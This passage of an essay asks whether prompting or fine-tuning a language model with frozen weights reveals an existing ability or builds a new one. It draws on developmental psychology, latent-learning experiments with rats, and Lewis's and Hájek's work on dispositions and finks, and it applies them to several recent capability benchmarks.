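# Revealing or building an ability in language models with frozen weights

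## The distinction in human learners and what it takes for granted

Help can raise a learner's performance by revealing an ability the learner already had but did not show, or by building one the learner lacked. Psychologists have used some form of this distinction for about a century, mostly with children and laboratory rats. Researchers now apply it to language models, where they usually speak of "eliciting" or "teaching" an ability. They have also adopted some of its assumptions about what a learner is, and it is far from clear that a language model meets them.

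A ten-year-old is told that a coat costs 24 pounds after the shop has taken a quarter off the price, and is asked what it cost before. She adds a quarter of 24 to 24 and answers 30. Her teacher says only, "How much of the old price is left?" She thinks again and answers 32, which is right, since three quarters of 32 is 24. She may have already known how to work back from a part to the whole, and needed the question only to turn her attention to the right part. Or she may have had no idea that the quarter was a quarter of the old price until she learned it from the teacher's question. What the teacher saw fits both explanations, but the difference matters because in the first case the girl needs practice at reading problems carefully, and in the second she needs a lesson on fractions.

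The truth may also lie between the two. Perhaps she could already divide by three and multiply by four, and only didn't know when to do so. Whether she then "had the ability" depends partly on what counts as having an ability, which philosophers disagree about.

### Help as a way of measuring

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934, thought the effect of help was worth measuring in its own right. He described two children who both performed like eight-year-olds when they worked alone, so an ordinary test would have given them the same score. With slight assistance, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other got no further than problems meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and with help the *zone of proximal development*, and he thought it a better guide to the child's coming progress than the unaided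 score. He thought the abilities in this zone were still maturing, rather than finished but hidden, or absent.

Later psychologists turned the idea into a procedure called *dynamic assessment*. In its simplest form, the assessor tests the child without help, then helps, then tests again without help. Some assessors give hints in a fixed order, from vague to nearly a complete solution, and record how many the child needs. A child who needs only one vague hint probably had most of the ability beforehand, unlike a child who needs the whole method spelled out.

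If the girl solves a new coat problem at next week's retest with no hint, something in her has changed. But this does not settle whether the hint revealed an ability or built one, because a reminder of something half-forgotten can last just as a lesson can. Comparing the size of the help with the size of the gain gives better evidence. Suppose that after one question about a coat she can also work back from a part to the whole in problems about recipes, journeys and savings. The teacher's eight words did not contain all that, so most of it was presumably there already. If she can now solve only coat problems, the case for building is stronger, though the ability built is small.

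### Learning and performance

Psychologists use the more general terms "learning" and "performance" for what the teacher is trying to separate. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reserve "learning" for relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that help people remember over the long term and apply what they learned in new situations. "Performance" is what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and it fluctuates for many temporary reasons. Teachers and experimenters can't observe learning directly, so they infer it from performance at a later time or on a different task.

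Performance during practice does not always show how much a person has learned. In 1954, Adams and Reynolds had Air Force trainees follow a target on a revolving wheel with a wand, and varied the rests between trials. Tiredness slowed or stopped the trainees' improvement, but a test after it had worn off showed that they had kept learning. In 1929, Krueger had people study lists of words until they could recall every word, then had some of them continue for the same number of trials again. The extra study could not raise a perfect score, but those who had continued remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. Conversely, practising one thing repeatedly in a single block usually improves performance during the session, while spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term learning. Soderstrom and Bjork even say that the conditions that produce the most errors in practice are often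 the ones that produce the most learning.

Memory researchers draw a related distinction that fits the hint more closely. In 1966, Tulving and Pearlstone distinguished what is *available* in memory (what the person has stored) from what is *accessible* (what the person can retrieve at a given moment). A name on the tip of the tongue is available but temporarily inaccessible. In these terms, a revealing hint makes something accessible, and a building hint adds to what is available. This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between learning and performance, as Soderstrom and Bjork acknowledge. One reason is that a hint might add nothing to what the girl has stored but make part of it easier to retrieve for years afterwards, which would be both a lasting change and a case of revealing.

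A poor score is weak evidence that a learner lacks an ability, and a learner who scores well with help may not keep the ability. Experimenters therefore need a way to detect learning that has happened but doesn't show in the score.

### The rats that found food on day eleven

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1930. Many psychologists at the time believed that animals learn only through reinforcement, meaning a reward such as food that follows the behaviour. H. C. Blodgett had cast doubt on this in 1929 with an experiment on rats in mazes, and Tolman and Honzik essentially repeated that experiment.

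They ran three groups of rats through a complex maze of T-shaped junctions once a day for 17 days and counted errors, meaning entries into blind alleys. One group found food in the goal box on every run. Another never found food, and the experimenters lifted these rats out when they reached the goal. The third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it on every run from day 11. In Soderstrom and Bjork's redrawing of the results, the rats that found food every day made the fewest errors over the 17 days, and those that never found food made the most. Until day 11, the third group made about as many errors as the rats that never found food. Its errors then dropped abruptly to about the level of the rats that found food every day.

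The argument depends on the speed of that drop. A rat finds the food only at the end of its run, so the food on day 11 could not affect a run until day 12. According to a textbook account, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the late-fed rats already matched the always-fed rats on day 12, after one rewarded run compared with eleven. If rats learned the layout only through reward, the late-fed group should have improved from day 12 at roughly the same pace as the always-fed group had from day 2. Tolman and Honzik concluded instead that the late-fed rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food, and had made little use of it until they had a reason to.

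The educational psychologist Ormrod (2008) points out that both groups without food improved somewhat before any reward arrived, so their learning was not wholly hidden. The late-fed rats also went on to do slightly better than the always-fed ones. Neither detail undermines the main inference that the rats had learned a good deal more than they showed before day 11.

It is more open to dispute what the experiment proves about reinforcement. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found several persistent errors. One was the claim that such experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. Another was that behavioural theories could not explain the results, which left Tolman's "cognitive map", an inner representation of the maze, as the only explanation. A behaviourist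 might reply that getting out of the maze may itself have been a mild reward, which the unfed rats received every day. This dispute is about how the rats learned the maze and in what form they stored it. On either account, their learning was "latent" in the sense used here, because they had learned most of the maze before the food appeared.

Later work strengthened the case for this reading. Seward found in 1949 that half an hour of free exploration was enough to produce the effect, and that rats which had explored for longer knew the maze better, as one would expect if they learned it while exploring. In 1954, Stevenson found something similar in children, some as young as three. The children searched through a series of objects for a key to open a box, and some of the objects were irrelevant to the task. When Stevenson later asked for the irrelevant objects, the children found them relatively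 quickly if those objects had been in the place they had searched. The effect was stronger in older children.

"Latent" has an unusually clear meaning in the maze experiment because the food could change how much a rat gained by running straight to the goal, but it held no information about which way to turn. The experimenters also knew where the rats' knowledge had come from, since they had put the rats in the maze themselves on ten known days. The girl's teacher has neither advantage. She does not know what the girl learned in earlier years, and her question about the old price contained information, some of which may have been exactly what the girl was missing. Most help that people give to each other and to language models is like the teacher's question in this respect.

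### What the human case assumes

Dynamic assessment and the maze experiment both rely on facts about learners so ordinary that psychologists seldom have to mention them.

Help can leave a *trace*, a change in the learner that outlasts the help. The unaided retest is meant to detect that change. The same capacity for change makes learners hard to measure, because people can learn from the test itself. Once the teacher has asked the girl a question, nobody can test the girl as she was before she heard it. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, observe that educational tests and AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) both developed around the assumption that ability stays fixed during the test. Students can violate that assumption, since practice on the test and feedback about it can change the ability being tested.

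A learner also has a single history. The teacher cannot return the girl to the moment before the hint and wait five more minutes to see whether she would have solved the problem alone, or compare her with a duplicate who gets no hint. Tolman and Honzik could not do this with a rat either, so they compared groups, using the never-fed rats to estimate what the late-fed rats would have done without food. This works for averages if the groups were alike to begin with, but it doesn't show what any particular rat would have done. The teacher has only one girl, so she must rely on what she knows about similar children and about the girl's work on other problems.

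The learner also stays the same person throughout. The girl who passes next week's retest is the girl who failed today, so the teacher can say that she has learned something or that she could do it all along. Both statements compare one person at two times. Learning changes people, sometimes a great deal, but nobody supposes that a lesson on fractions creates a second pupil alongside the first.

### A language model's weights, context and fine-tuning

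A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns these into numbers. A long series of multiplications and additions then converts the numbers into a probability for every token that might follow. The program picks one of the likely tokens, often partly at random, and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats this process to write a reply one token at a time.

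The numbers the program multiplies by are called the model's *weights*. The developer sets them during training by running the model on an enormous quantity of text, comparing its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the weights hold whatever the model has retained from its training. Meta's LLaMA models, which researchers often use for experiments, have their approximate number of weights in their names, so LLaMA-2-7B has about seven billion and LLaMA-3-70B has about seventy billion. The weights are just a list of numbers, and a developer can store them in files like any other data.

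The *context* is the text that the model receives when somebody uses it: the instructions, the question, any examples or documents, and the reply so far. If the teacher's hint were meant for a language model, she would type it here. The hint then becomes part of the model's input and can change the output a great deal. A new conversation begins with a new context. Some chatbots appear to remember earlier conversations, typically because the software around the model has saved notes and put them into the new context.

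*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes some or all of the weights. The developer may train the model to imitate examples of good answers, or may let it produce its own answers and adjust the weights to make the highly rated ones more probable. Both methods produce a new set of weights. The developer can save it alongside the old set and run the model with either.

Weights are *frozen* when they do not change while somebody uses or tests the model. People ordinarily use chatbots this way, and even a long conversation changes the context but not the weights. "Frozen" describes how people are running the model at the time, so the same model stops being frozen when a developer starts to fine-tune it. A frozen model can still give different answers to the same prompt, because picking tokens involves chance.

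People have no neat equivalent of this division. When the girl hears a hint, she responds to it and may also remember it, and no one can switch off the remembering while leaving her response unchanged. Researchers on language models have nevertheless borrowed the psychologists' terms. *Latent learning* (2025) takes its title from Blodgett and Tolman and applies the idea to information in a model's training that is irrelevant to its task at the time. The paper proposes that a separate memory of past experiences would let a model use such information more flexibly than the weights alone allow.

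Vygotsky's zone has made the same journey. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, treat worked examples in the context as the help, and sort problems by whether the help makes a difference. Write F for the score of an answer, τ for the pass mark, y₀ for the model's answer without examples and y₁ for its answer with them. A problem lies in the model's zone of proximal development when

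F(y₀) < τ < F(y₁),

that is, when the model fails without the examples and passes with them. Problems that it passes without examples count as prior knowledge, and problems that it fails even with them count as out of reach.

y₁ depends on which examples the tester supplies. Cui and Sachan wanted the best ones, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. They instead gathered a pool of candidates for each problem and added examples one at a time, each time taking the one that most raised the probability of the correct answer. They tested eight LLaMA models on two sets of problems, one of school mathematics and one of judging whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something. With examples chosen this way, a model with eight billion weights did about as well on the mathematics as the two models with seventy billion. A common method, which picks examples that resemble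 the question, did around 20% worse on average. Some examples changed correct answers to incorrect ones.

The measured zone therefore depends on both the model and the tester's search. Cui and Sachan accept this and describe their zone as only part of the true one, since better examples than theirs may exist. They also used the correct answers to select the help, which raises the worry that the hint supplied some of the answer. The same worry applies when a teacher uses the answers to choose hints for her pupils. A clearer difference from dynamic assessment is that they tested the model with and without help but did not retest it without help afterwards.

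Truong and colleagues list both fine-tuning and learning from the context as ways AI systems change, so that a single measurement cannot capture their ability. For a model with frozen weights, the two call different assumptions into question. Clearing the context removes the hint and leaves the weights unchanged, which challenges the assumption that help can leave a trace. A tester can also restore the starting state at will, because the weights are stored in a file, or give the hint to only one of two identical copies, so the learner can no longer be assumed to have a single history. Fine-tuning does leave a trace, but in a new set of weights, and the old set can still be run unaltered. This challenges the assumption that the learner who failed is the same individual as the one who later succeeds.

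## What it means to have an ability that is not showing

To tell whether help revealed an ability or built one, a tester needs some idea of what it means to have an ability without showing it. Philosophers have worked on this question since Aristotle, mostly using examples about people, glasses and electrical wires. Some of their distinctions are easier to apply to a model with frozen weights than to a child, because the tester knows which parts of the model the help changed.

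### Aristotle's two potential knowers

Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, distinguished three senses in which someone may be "a knower". Every human being is a knower in the sense of belonging to a species that can acquire knowledge. A person who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, even while thinking about something else, because he can use his knowledge at will unless something external prevents him. A person who is currently recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. Aristotle called both the untaught person and the person who knows grammar but is not using it potential knowers, but with different kinds of potential, just as a boy and a grown man are both potential generals in different senses.

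The untaught person has to be changed by instruction before he can use any grammar, while the grammarian only has to start using what he knows. Aristotle doubted whether using this knowledge alters the grammarian at all, since it would be absurd to say that building a house alters the builder. He added that whatever takes a person from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else". Building an ability corresponds to the step from ignorance to knowledge, and revealing one to the step from knowledge to its use.

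Language models have counterparts to all three knowers. A network with newly set random weights can learn grammar but has not learned any. A trained model that nobody is running is like the idle grammarian. When it runs and completes a sentence correctly, it is like the person recognising the letter.

The girl with the coat problem is harder to classify. Perhaps she knew how to work back from a part to the whole, but she could not use that knowledge at will, or she would have used it before her teacher stepped in, since nothing outside her was stopping her. So she was not quite like Aristotle's grammarian, who needs only the wish to use his knowledge. If she did know the method, she was not like the untaught person either. A model that fails on one wording of a question and succeeds on another is in a similar position. Children and models may need anything from a nudge to a page of directions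 to succeed.

### "Can" relative to which facts?

The word "can" causes some of this trouble. David Lewis, an American philosopher, used himself as an example in a 1976 paper on time travel. Unlike an ape, he could speak Finnish in the sense that he had the larynx and nervous system for human speech. In another sense he could not, because he had never learned it. Lewis saw no contradiction, because saying that someone can do something means that doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the conversation usually makes clear which ones. Speaking Finnish was compatible with Lewis's anatomy, but not once his education was also taken into account.

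Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, states this as a rule: relative to a given set of facts, someone can do a thing if and only if those facts are compatible with his doing it. Adding facts to the set can therefore remove abilities but never add them.

People who agree about every detail of a language model may still disagree about what it can do, because they hold different things fixed. Suppose a model gets a coat problem wrong. Someone who holds only its design fixed (how many weights it has and how the program combines them) may say it can solve the problem, since it would do so with suitable weights. Someone who also holds its actual weights fixed will agree only if some context would lead it to the answer. Someone who holds the prompt fixed as well will agree only if the program has a fair chance of picking the correct tokens. Someone who holds even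 those random picks fixed will say the model can do only what it did.

Garrett thinks the rule is too simple. Speaking Finnish is *logically* compatible with never having learned it, because an untaught person miraculously speaking it involves no contradiction. It is also compatible with Donald Trump's being President, but it would be absurd to conclude that anyone can speak Finnish relative to that fact. The relevant facts must bear on success, and they presumably include the laws of nature.

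Garrett reports a more basic complaint from James Van Cleve. A man threatened by a crocodile can escape relative to some facts but not relative to others. If no set of facts is better than the rest, there is no further answer to whether he can escape, and he would reasonably want one. But his situation determines which facts matter, such as how fast he runs and how close the crocodile is, and the purpose of a test can do the same for a model. A company that has settled on one prompt for its customers needs to know what the model does with that prompt, whereas someone worried about misuse has to consider prompts nobody has tried yet.

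Lewis left another proposal in notes found after his death. As Garrett describes it, someone is able to do a thing if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that would cause failure and would still be there if circumstances were slightly different. An unlucky choice of words in a prompt is not an obstacle, because a small rewording removes it, but a gap in the model's training is. This fits the ordinary judgement that a model has an ability even if it fails on one phrasing in a hundred. The proposal gives less guidance when the only successful prompt is long and peculiar, because reaching that prompt takes more than a small change.

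### Tests that change what they test

Philosophers call fragility a *disposition* because a fragile thing tends to break when struck. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) recalls that all philosophers once accepted a simple analysis of dispositions, and that many still did. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s exactly when it would give r if it underwent s. Most tests of ability rest on the same idea. To find out whether a model can solve coat problems, a tester gives it some and looks at the answers.

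C. B. Martin published the standard counterexample in 1994, and Hájek retells it in *Minkish dispositions*. A dead wire is connected to a machine called an electro-fink, which instantly makes the wire live when a conductor touches it and keeps it live only while the contact lasts. The wire is dead when nothing is touching it, but anyone who tests it with a conductor will find it live, because the test creates the property it was meant to detect. Martin also described the machine running on a "reverse cycle", in which it makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so anyone who tests the wire will find it dead.

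Lewis calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as someone tested for it, like the conductivity of the live wire on the reverse cycle. If the test would instead produce a missing disposition, he calls its absence a finkish *lack*. Hájek notes that other philosophers use "fink" and "reverse fink" the other way round.

The finkish lack should worry teachers. If the girl learned from her teacher's question that the quarter was a quarter of the old price, then she was like the dead wire, because she couldn't solve the problem until the question made her able to.

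Lewis argues that the machine only has to react quickly, not instantly. He is replying to the objection that nothing in nature reacts instantly, so the wire on the reverse cycle would conduct during any delay. Suppose the response in question is a flow of current strong and long enough to electrocute someone, rather than just any flow. The machine can then be an ordinary circuit-breaker, which cuts off the current before it has flowed that long.

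Another objection is that the live wire and the machine form a package, and that the package is not disposed to conduct. Lewis answers by imagining a sorcerer who is fond of a glass. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but is ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the moment anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are certainly fragile. Lewis holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so he concludes that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, and that it is protected by a disposition of the sorcerer.

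### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps the idea of asking what would happen in a test, but requires the thing to stay the same in the relevant respect while the test goes on. When a fragile glass breaks, the blow and some property of the glass, such as the way its molecules bond, jointly cause the breaking. That property is the *causal base* of its fragility. On the repaired analysis, a thing x is disposed at time t to respond to s with r if and only if x has some property B at t that meets these conditions:

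1. B is intrinsic to x, which means that it concerns x itself and not its surroundings.
2. If s happened at t, and x kept B until some later time t′, x would respond with r.
3. In that case s and x's having B would together cause r, and no other intrinsic property of x would be a missing part of the cause.

The live wire on the reverse cycle would conduct if it stayed live while a conductor touched it, so it counts as disposed to conduct even though the machine would prevent it from conducting. The dead wire has no property that would make it conduct, and it conducts during a test only because the machine adds one.

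The last condition handles cases in which a thing has only part of a base and would gain the rest. Suppose a glass needs both B and B′ to break, but has only B, and a blow would give it B′. B would then be one of the causes of the breaking, but it seems wrong to call the glass fragile before the blow. Lewis therefore requires the base to include every property of the glass itself that is needed to cause the breaking.

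During the test, the base must stay in place, and the process that leads from it to the response must be free to run. That process requires some changes inside the thing being tested. As Lewis points out, a glass that stayed exactly as it was when struck would not bend or vibrate, so it would never break.

### Prompts keep the base and fine-tuning changes it

Lewis's analysis supports an argument for treating prompts and fine-tuning differently:

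1. Help reveals an ability only if the learner succeeds because of a causal base that it had before the help and kept throughout.
2. The causal base of a language model's responses is its weights, together with its fixed design.
3. A prompt leaves the weights as they were.
4. Fine-tuning changes the weights.
5. So success with a prompt can reveal an ability that the model already had, whereas success after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the unaltered model had the ability.

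The first premise applies Lewis's analysis to abilities, assuming that having an ability means being disposed to succeed in suitable circumstances. It also rules out the dead wire, whose success depends on something the test supplies.

In support of the second, two copies of a model with the same weights and design will assign the same probabilities to the next token when given the same context, apart from tiny rounding differences. If a developer changes the weights enough, the probabilities change too. A running model has other inner features, since it also computes many temporary numbers as it reads a prompt. But these are part of the process of responding, and freezing them would stop the model from responding at all.

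The third premise is true by definition when the weights are frozen. If the model succeeds with a prompt, it was already disposed to succeed when given that prompt.

Fine-tuning resembles the partial case in which a blow supplies B′. The adjustments may be small, and the model's later success may depend mostly on what it learned earlier. But if the model with its earlier weights would still fail the same question, those weights were not a complete basis for that success. This does not prove that the unaltered model lacked the ability, because a different prompt might have brought it out. Fine-tuning might even replace one sufficient basis with another. Lewis describes a glass whose basis for fragility would be replaced by a second one when the glass was struck. The glass would break, but its breaking would not manifest the fragility it had before the blow.

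Hájek, by contrast, thinks that the dead wire *is* disposed to conduct when touched, because it is the sort of wire that the machine can change, and other wires might not be. It is still not live. In his view, philosophers were wrong to equate an everyday property such as being live with a disposition to respond to a specified stimulus. Likewise, a model that a little fine-tuning would make good at fractions might be disposed to succeed after fine-tuning without being good at fractions now. The argument's conclusion therefore still holds if "ability" means the everyday property.

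The argument is also weaker than it may appear, because it shows only that a model which succeeds with a prompt was already disposed to succeed *with that prompt*. If the prompt contains the answer, the model may only be disposed to copy. Lewis's analysis does not settle which stimulus belongs to which everyday concept, and he did not intend it to. He points out that a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it without the antidote, and that we know to add "without the antidote" because we understand the concept of poison, not dispositions in general. Similarly, someone who says that a model can solve coat problems has to decide which prompts count as merely asking for a solution.

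### Where the model ends

A critic might reject the second premise. When somebody types a worked method into the context, the answer arguably comes from the weights *plus* the context. Each new prompt then makes a new system, with an intrinsic property that the unhelped system lacked, and prompting is no better than fine-tuning at showing that the ability was already there. The problem would arise even without a helper, because a model's own output goes into its context as it writes, so a model that works through a problem in steps would be changing the base of its ability throughout the test.

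Lewis allows that both parts of a pair may have dispositions. He is disposed to have a sensation of yellow in the presence of a yellow disc, the disc is disposed to cause that sensation in him, and the two together are disposed to produce it when they meet. But he resists crediting one part with what the other does. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist with a very large brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to grief, but the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother, since it depends on the brother's intrinsic properties. A prompt that contains the full solution is something like Willie's brother. The prompt and the weights together can produce the solution, but it would be misleading to credit the weights with solving the problem.

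Hájek is more willing to assign the disposition to the object and its environment together. In his example, a match in a kitchen full of oxygen is disposed to light, while an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. On this view, "what the model can do" always means what it can do in some environment, and the context may count as part of that environment or as part of what is being tested.

As a practical rule, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count a feature as part of the model if testers hold it fixed in every test, and as a background condition if testers vary it. They treat a language model as the function that its design and weights compute, and exclude the prompt, the method of picking tokens and even the procedure for splitting text into tokens. They regard this choice as largely conventional. A company that puts the same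 hidden instructions before every conversation might reasonably count them as part of its product.

The argument from the retained base therefore depends on what counts as part of the learner, and the purpose of the test can guide that choice. A test of what training has put into the weights should count only the weights, since otherwise the tester's own contribution would be part of the learner. A wider boundary makes more sense for predicting what a finished product will do, and the product may then have abilities that its weights lack.

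### Getting the answer for the right reason

Keeping the base in place does not solve every problem with dispositions. *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (Gundersen, 2017) examines two kinds of counterexample that Alexander Bird and Sungho Choi raised against Lewis's repair. A disposition is *masked* when something blocks the response although the base and the stimulus are both present, as when an antidote stops a poison from working. A disposition is *mimicked* when the usual response occurs in something that lacks the disposition. Lewis gives the example of a man who hates styrofoam so much that he tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish ends up broken, but it is at least doubtful that it was fragile.

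A language model's abilities can be masked or mimicked. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that intercepts every harmful output before a user can see it. The filtered system cannot produce such outputs, but the model inside still has the ability, which the filter masks. A mimicked ability is harder to spot, because the tester sees a correct answer and has to ask why it is correct. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating any benchmark score as evidence of a capability already assumes some theory of what being capable means. Operationalism avoids this question by defining the ability as whatever a particular test measures, but most people who read a test score want to know about more than the test.

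Harding and Sharadin think that machine learning researchers mostly use what they call the "orthodox" analysis, on which a model is able to do a task if there are *some* background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Because it requires reliability, the analysis rightly excludes a program that picks every token at random and occasionally produces a correct sum. It also allows for failures that don't reflect on the ability. In their running example, Kevin can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries, and he keeps that expertise even if he does badly in poor light.

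However, a model can succeed without doing the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly replies with 57, but this isn't evidence that it can add. Similarly, Kevin might have memorised every vase in the test, or he might be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be shabbier. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that the model BERT owed much of its success at judging whether one statement follows from others to three crude rules. One rule was to say yes when the statements shared enough words. BERT did worse on examples for which the rules gave wrong answers.

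The example is easy to extend to other sums, which answers a defender of the orthodox analysis who might object that a single lucky 57 is not reliable success. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function that turns questions into inputs for the model. One such function computes the correct sum and puts it in the instruction, placing "output 57" before the question about 23 and 34, and "output 58" before the question about 24 and 34. With this function, a model that can only copy numbers would succeed on every sum. The orthodox analysis requires only that some successful background conditions exist, so by that standard the model can add.

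Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their analysis, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying", without supposing that the model has intentions. Outputs with a better explanation, such as copying or guessing, don't count as evidence for or against the ability.

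They suggest a test for this that looks only at behaviour. If a model is really adding, its answer should change when the tester changes the sum, such as by replacing 23 with 24, but not when the tester only rewords the question, such as from "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to output 57 fails the first half, since it will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24. A model instructed instead to output a random number between 50 and 60 is likely to fail the second half, because its answer may change when the tester only replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". The tester discards outputs that fail and checks how often the rest are correct, though the evidence is weak if few remain.

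This rules out prompts that contain the answer, provided the tester changes the question and the supplied answer separately. If the two change together, a model that copies the answer will appear to be adding.

The added condition also helps with models that can do something but rarely do it. Developers often train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly affects how often the model tries, not how well it does when it tries. They admit that a perfect version of such training would be awkward for their account. If no prompt could make a model try to write hate speech, most people would say the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers discuss the same difficulty in people, such as a dancer who would dance well if she tried but is too nervous to try.

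Prompts that supply a *method* are harder cases. Suppose a model fails coat problems until the prompt tells it to divide the sale price by the fraction of the old price that is left. It then divides 24 by three quarters and answers 32. If the sale price rises to 30 pounds, it answers 40, and it still answers correctly when the problem is reworded. It passes the test for trying, and it succeeds. Since the prompt is only a background condition, the analysis implies that the model could already solve coat problems before anyone wrote the method down. The retained-base argument supports the same conclusion, because the weights that followed the instruction were there before the prompt. But those weights may have contained only the ability to follow an instruction about division, and the prompt may have supplied everything the model needed to know about discounts.

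A stricter test could replace the method with a wrong one, telling the model to multiply by the fraction instead. The problem would be the same, so a model whose output was directed at solving it should still answer 32. A model that depended on the instruction would answer 18, and by this standard its earlier success would not count. But a child who relied on a wrong rule from her teacher would also answer 18, and we would still say she was trying to find the old price. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it can be hard to decide which changes are relevant to a task, and they consider only changes the model might meet in use. When behaviour doesn't settle the question, they suggest examining the model's internal processing. This might show whether the calculation depends on the instruction, but not whether a model that needs the instruction can already solve the problem.

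## Help in the prompt leaves no lasting change

With a frozen model, a tester knows the result of an unaided retest beforehand, because clearing the context returns the model to its state before the hint. This suggests a short argument about all help given in a prompt:

1. Building an ability in a learner requires a trace.
2. Help in the context leaves no trace in a model with frozen weights.
3. So help in the context can't build an ability in such a model, and can only reveal one.

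This argument concerns what a model keeps after the help, rather than during it as in the retained-base argument. If it were sound, researchers could conclude that a prompt had revealed an ability without reading the prompt. Prompts can contain almost anything, so this is some reason to doubt the argument.

### What changes while the model runs

Much changes inside a frozen model while it reads a prompt. The program turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of *transformer blocks*. In each block, an *attention* layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a small network called a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes the result. These steps produce temporary numbers called *activations*. The teacher's question about the old price can affect a model's answer because the attention layers carry information from the question to the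 tokens of the answer.

For every token, each attention layer computes a *key*, which helps determine how strongly that token affects later ones, and a *value*, which holds the information it passes on. Neither changes as the reply gets longer, so the program stores both in a *key-value cache* for the rest of the conversation instead of recomputing them for each new token. For LLaMA-2-7B at the usual precision, the cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, so a 2,000-token hint adds about a gigabyte, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the weights.

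Clearing the context discards the cache. Some companies keep the cache of a long prompt for a while to avoid processing the same text twice, but this only saves time and money. Running the same text through the same weights would produce the same cache, and a conversation that doesn't include the text doesn't benefit from the cache.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model loses when its context no longer holds the record of earlier attempts. It has 20 text games with hidden rules that are new or contradict common sense. In one, the player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard doesn't help. A model plays each game five or ten times and has to discover the rules from the results. The "learning gain" is its average score in the last two or three rounds minus its average in the first two or three. For comparison, the best human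 player of each game reached a peak score of 84 on average. When the program put the full record of earlier rounds into the context, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4. When the program discarded the record after each round, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Opus 5 lost 5.1. Opus 5 started every round without a record, so its loss can't come from forgetting and must have another explanation, such as chance or harder later rounds (half of the games changed their characters, objects or layout each time).

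These results are what the second premise predicts. The premise that building requires a trace is harder to defend.

### A game that nobody had played

Suppose someone invents a card game this morning. Red beats blue on odd-numbered turns, blue beats red on even-numbered turns, and anyone who wins three turns in a row must give up their best card to the loser. She gives a model these rules in the prompt and asks what to play on turn four, after winning the last two. The model replies that blue would win the turn, but she would then have to give up her best card, so she might prefer to lose with red. When she clears the context and asks again without the rules, the model can only guess which game she means.

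The rules of the game were invented after the model was trained, so they were not in its weights. The model can play the game only while the rules are in its context. It seems natural to say that the rules gave the model a new ability, which it lost when they were removed. If so, building an ability in a model does not require a lasting change to it.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, ran a similar test on a large scale. Specialists wrote 500 contexts containing information that models were unlikely to have met in training. They invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. They also altered real facts and collected obscure or very recent ones. They then set 1,899 tasks that depended on this material, including some on the mechanics of new games. A correct answer had to meet every requirement on a checklist averaging 16.6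 items. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, solving 23.7% of the tasks. With the contexts removed, it solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks. The strict marking partly explains why the first score was low, but the drop to 0.9% shows that nearly all of the model's successes depended on the text it was given.

A defender of the argument can reply that the relevant ability is the general one of following unfamiliar rules, which GPT-5.1 already had. Dou and colleagues take a similar view, that the knowledge in these tasks is new but the model brings its own capacity to reason with it. They are surely right that the rules alone are not enough, since a model that reasoned badly would play the card game badly even with the rules in its prompt.

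But it doesn't follow that the model could already play this game. By the same reasoning, anyone who can read and follow instructions can already play every card game that people will ever invent, and we don't normally talk that way. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, note that knowing the rules and opening moves of chess is part of being skilled at it. Someone who has never heard of chess can't play it yet, even if she might be able to learn it in an afternoon.

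The defender might instead make the first premise true by definition, restricting "building" to lasting changes as Soderstrom and Bjork restrict "learning". The rules of the card game would then not have built anything, but they did not reveal an ability to play it either, because the model lacked information it needed. The step from "not building" to "revealing" depends on the assumption that all successful help does one or the other. The new definition makes that assumption false, because help can also supply something the learner lacks without causing a lasting change.

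If the weights alone can't play the game, putting the rules in the prompt does not reveal that they can. Counting the weights and the rules together as the learner doesn't change this.

### H.M. and the star in the mirror

People, too, can hold information in mind without forming a lasting memory of it. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to try to control his severe epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *The Nature of Amnesia*, but could not turn it into permanent memories. His intelligence and command of language were normal.

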